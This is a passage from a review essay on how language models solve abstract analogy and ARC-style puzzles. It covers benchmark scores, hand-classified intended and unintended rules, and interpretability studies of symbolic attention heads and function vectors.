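The first two scores come from LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI* and *ARC-AGI v2* leaderboards, and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 91.25% of a hidden set of puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

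Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The games and the model were the same, so the lower score understated what the model could do.

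Even when a hidden test set prevents a model from recalling the answers, the model can still rely on an accidental rule. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard by writing programs and testing them. Testing a program on the demonstrations eliminates only rules that don't fit them, so an accidental rule that fits will pass.

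ARC-AGI-3 is harder to pass by accident, because a player who misunderstands a game's rules will waste moves. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing compact logical rules for how each game worked, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that its rules were sound for those games, but it does not show that people use the same rules.

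### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

The most detailed study of the rules behind right answers used older models. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 ConceptARC problems to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each problem as digits or as an image, with or without the ability to run Python code. They had to give the output grid as digits and state the rule in words. Mitchell, who co-wrote two of the critical studies of letter strings, also co-wrote this one.

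The human data came from the original ConceptARC study. Online participants saw pictures and drew their answers with an editing tool. The table shows the percentage of correct grids, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
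| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

When the tasks were presented as text, o3 did slightly better than people. Beger and colleagues scored answers strictly on layout, which affected Claude the most. Its score would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5% if they had accepted correct grids in other formats, such as with commas between the rows.

Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and incorrect. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. To check how much the classification depended on who did it, four people separately classified 192 of the rules. Any two of them agreed on about 85%, which is reasonable for a task like this but leaves some cases open to dispute.

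### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one puzzle, each demonstration shows several objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave essentially the same rule. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit every demonstration.

Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. It fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong output for the test grid. This could happen if, for example, all the objects were the same size, because the rule would then depend entirely on the colour codes.

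| | Objects from top to bottom | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | blue (1), green (3), yellow (4), red (2) | blue and red | blue and red |
| Test | yellow (4), blue (1), red (2), green (3) | yellow and green | blue and red |

The codes are arbitrary. If green had been 1 and blue 3, the pictures would be the same, but Gemini's rule would no longer fit the demonstration.

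In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. With the strip 3 5 8, both rules give 5. With 5 3 8, Claude's rule still gives 5, but the middle colour is 3. On the test grid, Claude's rule happened to give the middle colour, so the answer counted as correct.

Extra test grids don't always expose an accidental rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by choosing the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A shape that is partly covered often has fewer visible cells. The rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible and a shape above it were thin.

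### How often the rule was the intended one

The table covers only correct grids and shows the percentage of rules in each class. The models worked in text and could run Python.

| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |

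Beger and colleagues report that about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. In the run without Python, where o3 scored 77.1%, the share was 32%.

That comparison is less certain than it looks. People and o3 gave the intended rule almost equally often, so the contrast depends on the 18.8% of human rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If those are left out, 9% of people's rules were unintended or incorrect, which is still far lower than o3's share. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%. The true figure is probably much closer to 9%, since paid participants who have already solved the puzzle have little reason to describe the rule carefully, but the study cannot confirm this.

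People also saw the grids as pictures, while the models received digits that stood for colours, except in the image tests. A person looking at a picture could not have sorted the colours by their digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use such shortcuts if they received digits. When o3 worked from images, 30% of its 140 correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so the digits in the input do not explain the whole difference. But o3 still had to answer in digits, and some of these rules may have come from misreading the picture.

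A stronger reason to care about the distinction comes from the wrong grids, which the table leaves out. More than half of o3's wrong grids in this run (52.1%) came with an unintended rule, and only 9.4% with the intended one. Combining these figures with those for the correct grids shows how often each sort of rule led o3 to the right answer:

| o3's rule | Number of problems | Grid correct |
|---|---|---|
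| Intended | 275 | 96% |
| Unintended | 137 | 55% |

The intended and unintended rules both fitted every demonstration, but the unintended ones failed on the next grid almost half the time. They may have failed more often partly because o3 resorted to them on harder puzzles. Even so, they were clearly less reliable on new cases, at least as o3 applied them.

### Why scores mislead in opposite directions

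The next table compares accuracy with how often each model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. The models could run Python in both conditions. The rule figures for text combine Beger and colleagues' results for correct and incorrect grids.

| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
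| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

In text, o3 and Gemini solved many problems without finding the intended rule, so their accuracy overstates how often they found it. This was not the case for Claude, which found the intended rule as often as o3 but scored 20 points lower because it often failed to apply the rule.

When the problems were presented as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Gemini stated the rule four times as often as it produced the correct grid. The models frequently misjudged the size of the grid, put an object slightly out of place or used the wrong code for a colour. Beger and colleagues found visual errors like these in 49% of o3's image problems, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 because it let the model use image-processing software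 to read the picture.

Vision and writing out a large grid are both auxiliary demands here, in Hu and Frank's sense. In text, o3 beat people by 19 points on puzzles about counting, whose answers are often very small grids. On puzzles about removing stray cells from a pattern, where the solver has to reproduce the rest of the grid exactly, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. Copying errors don't explain all of that gap, because these puzzles also had one of the highest shares of unintended rules.

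Misreading the grid does not explain all of o3's failures on images. Even with Python, o3 missed the intended rule on 60% of the problems. It's often impossible to tell whether o3 misread the grid or read it correctly but failed to understand it.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

If models use the numerical order of the colour codes, they should do worse when the codes have no such order. Beger and colleagues tested this with a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing each digit in the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

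Replacing the digits in ARC grids with other symbols is a counterfactual variant of the same kind as a symbol alphabet. It needs no human control, because the pictures that people see would not change. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles has fitted GPT-5.2 to the usual digits. They call the experiment preliminary, and it does not show whether the model lost accuracy because its shortcuts stopped working or because it had more trouble reading the grids. Rows of punctuation may split into tokens less regularly than rows of digits. In Lewis and Mitchell's digit matrices, a similar substitution lowered GPT-4's score by only two points, but those grids were much smaller.

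A better test would keep the digits but shuffle which colour each one stands for. The grids would be just as easy to read. A rule about objects would still work, but a rule like Gemini's would usually give a different answer after each shuffle.

### Did the models use the rules they stated?

A model might solve a puzzle one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked for this by comparing the rule a model stated with the grid it produced, whether or not the grid was correct. On puzzles given as text, the rule and the grid matched for 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's.

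This check proves little about correct grids, because if an unintended rule and the intended one give the same output, the model could have used either. The wrong grids are more informative. o3 stated an unintended rule for 61 of them, and since so few of its grids didn't match the stated rule, at least 50 of those 61 must have matched. A model that had used the intended rule would be unlikely to produce them. It's also unlikely that o3 made a random error and then invented a rule to justify it, because the rule would have had to fit all the demonstrations too. So o3 evidently used unintended rules in many of its failures, and it probably used them in some of its successes.

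The rules also varied between attempts. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the problems three times, in text and without Python. The overall share of rules in each class hardly changed, but a model's rule stayed in the same class all three times for only about 55% of the problems. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 problems, compared with 57% in the single run above. So for many puzzles o3 could find the intended rule but did not do so reliably.

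### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

A few demonstrations can never determine a single rule, so a solver who finds a different rule that fits them has not made a logical error. Beger and colleagues likewise say they don't regard unintended rules as incorrect. Literal answers to letter-string problems are not logical errors either.

Chollet's preference for simple rules is meant to settle such cases, but which rule is simpler depends on the concepts a solver starts with. A person can treat "the top object" as a single idea but needs several steps to sort by size and then by colour code. In Python, sorting a list by two properties takes one short line, while finding the top object requires first grouping cells into objects. Gemini received rows of digits, so its rule may have been the simpler one for it.

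The sorting therefore measures whether models form the abstractions people would form, not whether they abstract at all. Webb and colleagues allow that models may reason by a very different route, so this distinction matters less to their claim than to claims that a high ARC score shows humanlike intelligence. It also matters in practice, because people who give a system a few examples usually expect it to continue as they would, and o3's unintended rules often did not meet that expectation.

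All of this evidence about stated rules comes from models released in 2025. Newer models score much higher on ARC-AGI-2, and they would probably have missed many of those points if they had relied on unintended rules, which often failed for o3. But Beger and colleagues have not classified the rules of any later model, so the share of unintended rules behind current scores is unknown.

### Ten test grids for every puzzle

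Another way to detect accidental rules is to test each concept with more puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle combines a layout (the objects in the grid), a selector (which of them to change) and an action (what to do to them). For example, a layout with a yellow frame, the selector "objects inside the frame" and the action "colour green" make a puzzle about inside and outside.

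Mondorf and colleagues made ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Because the puzzles are new, models could not have seen them in training, whereas the original ConceptARC has been public since 2023.

They tested eight open-weight reasoning models, all in text. The table shows the three best averages.

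| | Test grids solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.41 |

Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23.17%. With the same overall accuracy, it would have solved all ten for about 63% of the puzzles if it had either found a fully general rule or failed completely on each puzzle, and for about 1% if its successes had fallen at random across the grids. The actual result lies between these, which suggests that the model often had a rule that worked for only some grids, or found the right rule on only some attempts. Each response gave a single grid, so the model had to work out the rule again every time, and Beger and colleagues' repeated runs show how much a model's rule can vary.

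Requiring all ten grids to be right is also a demanding standard. A solver who always knew the rule but carelessly got one grid in 20 wrong would get all ten right for only 60% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues do not report how people did on these puzzles, so the 23% can't be compared with a human score. At least one model solved all ten grids for 69% of the puzzles, so the low score is mostly not due to the puzzles themselves. Larger commercial models might do much better than these open ones.

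A further experiment suggests that too many accidental rules fit three demonstrations. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on the demonstrations alone. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids, and all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 per puzzle, it solved 77.4% of the grids, and all ten for 58.3% of the puzzles, well ahead of Qwen. More demonstrations rule out more wrong rules, but they also give the network more to learn from. The result may not apply to large models, which start with much knowledge from other training.

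### Operations and concepts inside the models

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. They recorded a model's activity at the end of the third demonstration, when it should have enough information to determine the rule, and averaged it over eight different sets of demonstrations for each puzzle. They then measured how often two puzzles with the same label, such as the same action, were closer than two with different labels; chance is 50%. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B at the layer where the effect of action was strongest.

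| Puzzles share | Closer to each other (%) |
|---|---|
| Action (such as recolouring or moving) | 73.4 |
| Concept (such as "inside and outside") | 64.5 |
| Layout | 62.5 |
| Selector | 57.7 |

The early layers grouped puzzles mainly by layout, and the later ones mainly by action. Puzzles about moving objects were often close together even when their concepts differed and their rules were quite different. Because puzzles with the same action may also look alike, Mondorf and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comparisons between visually similar puzzles. The figure for action fell only to 71.6%. The model therefore seems to represent operations such as "move" or "remove" abstractly, and not just how the grids look.

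The low figure for selectors may be related to Gemini's mistake. Gemini correctly identified that two objects had to disappear, but chose them by size and colour code instead of by position. o3's rule for the same puzzle had the same fault. If models represent what happens to objects more clearly than which objects it happens to, we would expect many accidental rules of this form. This connection is tentative, because the two studies used different models, and a selector may be harder to detect in a model's activity but just as important to its answer.

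The measurements are also correlational, so Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the models rely on these representations to solve the puzzles. They propose to test this by shifting a model's activity for one puzzle towards the cluster for a different operation. If the model then carried out that operation instead, that would show the representation is part of how it reaches its answers.

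## What the models' internal workings show

The fourth dispute is whether language models contain mechanisms that handle relations independently of particular words or letters. Scores are only indirect evidence of how a model solves analogies, so researchers have looked for such mechanisms in open models, whose internal activity anyone can record and change.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that such machinery exists. Taylor Webb, who led the original GPT-3 study, is a co-author. The main reason for doubt comes from a University of Amsterdam group that includes Claire Stevenson, who led the study of children and changed alphabets. This group finds that the activity that most influences a model's answers is not the most abstract activity in the model.

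### Attention heads

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates these lists in a series of layers. Attention heads do part of this updating by moving information from one token to another. To update a token, a head computes a "query" from it and compares the query with a "key" from each earlier token. The head then brings over a mixture of "values", mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. Llama-3.1 70B, the model Yang and colleagues studied most closely, has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120 in all.

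Some attention heads do a job that is easy to describe, such as induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, illustrates this with the sequence A B C A B. With help from heads in earlier layers, the induction head finds the token that followed the first B and predicts C. This works well for copying but fails when the last token has not appeared earlier in the sequence.

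### A rule with arbitrary tokens

Yang and colleagues chose a task that this kind of copying cannot solve. They gave the model two examples of a pattern, and it had to complete a third.

| | ABA rule | ABB rule |
|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | iac ilege ilege |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | ptest yi yi |
| Problem | ks ixe ? | ks ixe ? |
| Answer | ks | ixe |

The tokens are random fragments of text, so the model can't rely on which words usually go together. Psychologists used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. Llama-3.1 70B solved 95% of the problems, compared with the 50% expected from picking one of the last two tokens at random.

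This score is good evidence against pure recitation, since almost none of these strings can have appeared in the training text. To explain the score, Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head work in sequence.

| Kind of head | Layers | Role in the ABA problem |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Matches the second "iac" to the first and records the position of the match, which marks the token as an A |
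| Symbolic induction | Middle | Combines the marks from both examples and predicts that the missing item is an A |
| Retrieval | Late | Finds the token that fills role A in the problem and outputs "ks" |

"A" is a variable here, a role that any token can fill. The symbolic induction heads continue a pattern of variables, much as ordinary induction heads continue a pattern of tokens. The two kinds are different heads, and across the model a head's score as one kind had a correlation of only 0.11 with its score as the other.

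### Separating the variable from the token

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of prompts like this one:

| | First prompt (ABA) | Second prompt (ABB) |
|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| Problem | ks ixe ? | ixe ks ? |
| Answer | ks | ks |

Each example ends in the same token in both prompts, and both answers are "ks", but the final "iac" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. The researchers copied a head's activity at the end of each example from the second prompt into the first. If the head carries only the token, the answer should stay the same. If it carries the variable (A or B), the model should now treat the first prompt as an ABB problem and become more likely to answer "ixe". Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to both original prompts, this shift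 can't come from copying over the second prompt's answer.

This patch identified symbol abstraction heads. To find symbolic induction heads, the researchers used the same pair of prompts but patched the very end of the prompt instead. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens in the problem, which changed the answer but not the variable.

The patching score measures how far each patch moves the answer. A model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and raising a token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies its odds against that other token by about 2.7. The score is

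(logit of ixe − logit of ks, after patching) − (logit of ixe − logit of ks, before patching)

In a hypothetical case, "ks" leads by 5 before the patch and by 3 after it. The score is −3 − (−5) = 2, so the odds of "ixe" have risen about sevenfold, although the model still answers "ks". A head can therefore contribute to the answer without being able to change it alone. Only a small share of the heads in Llama-3.1 70B had scores too high to be explained by chance, and they appeared in the predicted order, from early layers to late ones.

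Yang and colleagues then switched heads off, starting with the highest scorers. For all three kinds of heads, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off random heads, or the lowest scorers in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model for the same effect. They conclude that the heads are both necessary and sufficient for the task. By "sufficient" they mean only that changing the heads' activity changes the answer in the predicted way, not that these heads could solve the problem without the rest of the model.

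The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about which tokens were in the problem. But a simple classifier trained on these outputs to tell ABA from ABB was right more than 98% of the time on problems with completely different tokens, so the heads also carry a signal for the rule that does not depend on the tokens.

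The researchers looked for the same heads in 12 other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had all three kinds and solved nearly every problem after ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. This fits the idea that the heads make the task possible, but GPT-2 is also much older and smaller than most of the other models.

### What more examples add

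In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel tracked these heads in three smaller models as the number of examples rose from none to ten. The smallest, Gemma 2-2B, solved 17% of ABA problems after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. The same few heads had the most influence throughout, and that influence grew. On ABB problems, the patching score of Gemma's leading symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 to 7.4.

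Wessel then copied activity from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. The table shows the percentage of ABA problems solved.

| Activity copied | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| All three kinds of head | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Symbolic induction heads only | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| The same, from a prompt with different tokens | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
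| Random other heads | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

The second row overstates how much the rule alone helps. The two prompts shared tokens, so the retrieval heads could also carry over the answer, and copying only those heads raised Gemma's score to 67%. The fourth row is better evidence, because a prompt with different tokens can supply the rule but not the answer. In Llama, the rule transferred just as well from such a prompt. Gemma and Qwen lost a good part of the benefit, so their signal for the rule depends more on the tokens.

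Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a circuit the model already has rather than building a new one. If so, a model can score low on a task even when it has a circuit that can do it. But the copied activity came from runs in which the model had already worked out the rule from ten examples, so the experiment shows that Gemma could apply the rule once it was supplied, not that Gemma had found it from one example.

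The models also seem to have trouble at different stages. Copying only the symbol abstraction heads raised Llama's score from 60% to 82% and Qwen's from 27% to 57%, but Gemma's only from 17% to 20%.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether a model represents a relation in the same way when the language or the answer format changes. They compared two ways of summarizing a relation as a list of numbers.

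A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer. To find these heads for "opposite of", researchers give the model a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" and a scrambled version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They copy each head's activity from the intact prompts into the scrambled ones and measure how much more probable "dirty" becomes. Adding the function vector to the model's activity as it processes a prompt with no examples, such as "fast:", can make it answer "slow".

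A concept vector is also a sum of head outputs, but only from the heads that represent a relation most consistently. To find these heads, researchers compare each head's outputs on many pairs of prompts. They choose the heads whose outputs are similar when two prompts share a relation, whatever their format, and dissimilar when the relations differ.

Opiełka and colleagues tested seven relations, including opposites, synonyms, and cause and effect. They tested each with open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. If one set of heads both represented the relation abstractly and produced the answer, the two methods should have picked many of the same heads, but they picked few. Their top-20 lists shared no heads in Llama 3.1 70B, one in Llama 3.1 8B, one in Qwen2.5 72B and four in Qwen2.5 7B.

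The function vectors also changed with the format. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular, which means they had almost no similarity by the usual measure. An experiment on Llama 3.1 70B shows how this affects the model's answers. The prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of English words translated into French, and ended with "salty". Before any intervention, the model assigned 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for "opposite of". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

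| Source of the vector | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | sweet (+56) | sweet (+49) |
| Open questions in French | su (+31), dou (+27) | sweet (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket (+53) | sweet (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with an opening bracket. The function vector encoded the "opposite of" relation together with the language or layout of the prompts it came from, while the concept vector encoded little besides the relation.

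However, concept vectors generally have weaker effects, and they seem to work only when the relation is already in the prompt. In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues added each kind of vector to prompts with no examples. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer 58% of the time with function vectors and 2% with concept vectors. The researchers suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation that other heads then carry out, or may be a backup the model seldom uses. It is also unclear how much a model uses the task clusters that Mondorf and colleagues found in ConceptARC-100.

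The heads behind function vectors evidently help in several formats, even though their activity looks very different in each. When Opiełka and colleagues copied activity between formats in Llama 3.1 70B, the most effective heads came largely from the function-vector list and never from the top of the concept-vector list. The best single head raised the probability of the right answer by 41 points when the activity went from French questions to English ones and by 23 points from multiple-choice to English, but by only 2 points from English to multiple-choice.

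These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that their symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). Wessel's experiments support that link. Adding a function vector for ABA to prompts with no examples raised Gemma's score from 1% to 86%, and the score fell to 13% when she also switched off the retrieval heads. The vector seems to state the rule, and the retrieval heads then find the token that fits it. (She had to multiply the vector by 25 to get this effect. At its natural strength, the score was 2%.)

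The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of abstraction. Yang and colleagues showed that the signal for a rule persists when the tokens change, but all the ABA problems had the same layout. Opiełka and colleagues showed that the signal for a relation changes a great deal when the question format changes. A person who knows what "opposite" means can use it in either format. To the extent that a model relies on a separate version of the concept for each format, its ability is less general than the ABA results alone suggest.

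### When training does not require the rule

Large models learn from so much varied text that it is hard to tell why one developed such heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch so that they could control the training data. Each problem gave one example of an ABA or ABB pattern, followed by two new tokens that the network had to continue in the same pattern. Most of the networks were transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2.

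Their main measure, the flip rate, tests whether a network has a signal for the rule that works with any tokens. They recorded the network's activity at the third token of many examples and averaged it separately for each rule. On a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average:

new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

The flip rate is the percentage of problems on which this makes the network give the answer the opposite rule requires. It should be high if the network uses the same signal for a rule whatever the tokens are.

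Li and Webb then made it possible to solve the training problems without using any relation between tokens. For example, if odd-numbered tokens only fill role A in training and even-numbered tokens only fill role B, the last token is enough to identify the rule. It is odd in 7 62 7, so the rule must be ABA, and even in 7 62 62, so the rule must be ABB. A network can learn this shortcut without checking whether two tokens match.

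To compare the networks, Li and Webb measured the flip rate on problems with the roles reversed, where the tokens no longer reveal the rule. The flip rate was 98% when any token could fill either role and nearly zero when every token's role was fixed. Accuracy on ordinary test problems was close to perfect in both cases, so those scores alone could not distinguish the networks.

Reversing the roles creates a counterfactual variant of the task. The example 62 7 62 still follows ABA, but a network that relies on the shortcut will apply ABB because the example ends in an even number. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained on fixed roles failed these problems. With a much larger vocabulary, they passed even when every role had been fixed in training, probably because memorizing the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare the tokens.

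The variety of the training data also mattered in other ways. The table shows the flip rate, with no fixed roles, when a network first reached 95% accuracy.

| Tokens in the vocabulary | Rules | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 95 |

The networks with small vocabularies did develop the signal with enough training. With 50 tokens, developing it took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching high accuracy. A network with half a million parameters instead of 86 million had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut and so had to learn the rule.

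Attention was unnecessary. A plain network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. This weakens Webb and colleagues' suggestion about GPT-3 that transformers may be good at analogy because they compare items by similarity and separate what they match from what they retrieve. When Li and Webb changed each of these features in turn, the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher.

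The result without attention also shows that a high flip rate doesn't require a general system for handling variables. A network with two rules needs only one signal that distinguishes them. Even the transformers developed only some of the mechanisms that Yang and colleagues had found. They had symbol abstraction heads but not symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and they applied the rule in a different way. Li and Webb think more varied rules may be needed to produce the other two kinds of head.

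### From ABA to letter strings

An ABA problem depends on whether two tokens are the same, which an attention head can detect by comparing them directly. Successor problems depend on the order of the letters, which can't be read from the letters themselves. Models in earlier experiments could usually repeat an unfamiliar symbol but had trouble moving along an unfamiliar list, so a circuit for ABA may explain an ability that the critics never seriously disputed.

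Yang and colleagues extended their patching analysis to letter strings and to word analogies about opposites and synonyms, and found the same three stages in both. The heads that mattered for ABA and ABB also tended to matter for letter strings, but the overlap with word analogies was low, and on some comparisons the correlation was negative. The models seem to use a similar strategy for different relations, but not a single set of heads for all of them.

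Wessel also tested successor problems (a b c → a b d) and predecessor problems (b c d → a c d), all in the ordinary alphabet. The table shows the percentage solved.

| | Successor | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, two examples | 89.0 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B, ten examples | 99.8 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, two examples | 98.4 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ten examples | 100 | 100 |

A model with one general procedure for moving along the alphabet should do about equally well in both directions if the problems are otherwise equally hard. But these problems also differ in which letter changes. In a successor problem, the model can copy two letters before producing the new one, whereas in a predecessor problem it has to start with the new letter. The gap could come from the direction, the position of the new letter, or both.

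In Gemma, the leading symbolic induction head and the leading retrieval head were the same for letter strings as for ABA, but the leading symbol abstraction heads were different. One would expect this if the later stages are fairly general and each kind of relation has to be recognized in its own way. However, the analysis used only problems that Gemma had answered correctly, so it reveals little about why Gemma so often fails on predecessors. After two examples, only four pairs of predecessor problems were usable for some of the comparisons.

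In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues looked for a general representation of "previous" and "next" in Llama 3.1. They used familiar lists, such as days and months, and a task with no familiar order, in which the model had to name the nearest letter or word before or after a star. They scored each attention head on how consistently it represented a relation across different versions of the task, with 1 being a perfect match. The best head scored 0.75 for verbal relations such as "opposite of", but only 0.16 for "previous" and "next". Yet Llama 3.1 70B answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly and 62% of the questions with the star, so it could evidently find the next item in a list without one shared representation of "next".

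The same model solved 35% of letter-string problems in the style of Lewis and Mitchell when the alphabet was in its ordinary order, 10% when two letters were moved, 5% when five were moved, and none when ten or twenty were moved. Opiełka and colleagues connect this drop to the missing representation of "next". This is plausible and fits the behavioural results on permuted alphabets, but the evidence is thin, because they used only 20 prompts for each alphabet and the model failed most problems even in the ordinary one. Their method also detects only representations that show up as simple similarity between vectors, so it could have missed a more complicated encoding of "next".

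This finding is compatible with the letter-string results of Yang and colleagues. A model can have heads that apply "next letter" to many strings and still handle "next day" or "next symbol in this list" separately. That would explain why it does well on new strings in the ordinary alphabet and badly on new alphabets.

### Other routes to an analogy

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) describe another, quite different mechanism for analogy. They define an analogy as inferring that things which share some properties also share a further one. For example, if two animals both have feathers and one is a bird, the other is probably a bird too. They prove that training a simplified transformer on such facts can give the two animals similar internal representations, so that a fact learned about one carries over to the other.

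The model has to learn what the animals have in common before it learns the extra fact about one of them. If the order is reversed, it can learn every training fact and still fail to make the inference. Xu and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour in language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

This mechanism works by resemblance, as sceptics suspect models do, although the resemblance is between learned representations, not strings of text. It is also stored in the model's weights during training, whereas the ABA heads compare tokens the model has just read. Finding one of these mechanisms in a model is therefore little evidence that the model has the other, even though researchers call both "analogy".

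Harder analogies require choosing what to compare, which neither mechanism does by itself. An ABA problem has a fixed layout of tokens and involves only two rules. In Hofstadter and Mitchell's ijkk problem, the solver also has to choose how to group and read the letters. Patching between two prompts reveals only the activity that differs between them, so it would miss such a choice if the model made it the same way in both.

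These studies also examine how a model produces its next token right after reading the problem, whereas a reasoning model can store intermediate results in the text it writes before answering. The circuits found so far therefore do not explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on the permuted alphabet. Outside researchers cannot inspect its attention heads because OpenAI has not released its weights.

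Patching open models could still test the dispute over permuted alphabets more directly. Researchers could write pairs of prompts with the same source and target strings but different alphabets, so that only the order given in the prompt changes the answer. If the heads that carry the relation "next" in the ordinary alphabet also carried it in a new one, that would be evidence of a general relation. If they kept supplying the ordinary next letter, that would support the critics. If they carried the right relation but later heads produced the wrong letter, the error would come from finding the place in the list, as Webb and colleagues have argued. The researchers would need to include problems that the models get wrong, because the two sides explain those differently.

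## What the tests imply for judging how skills and goals generalize

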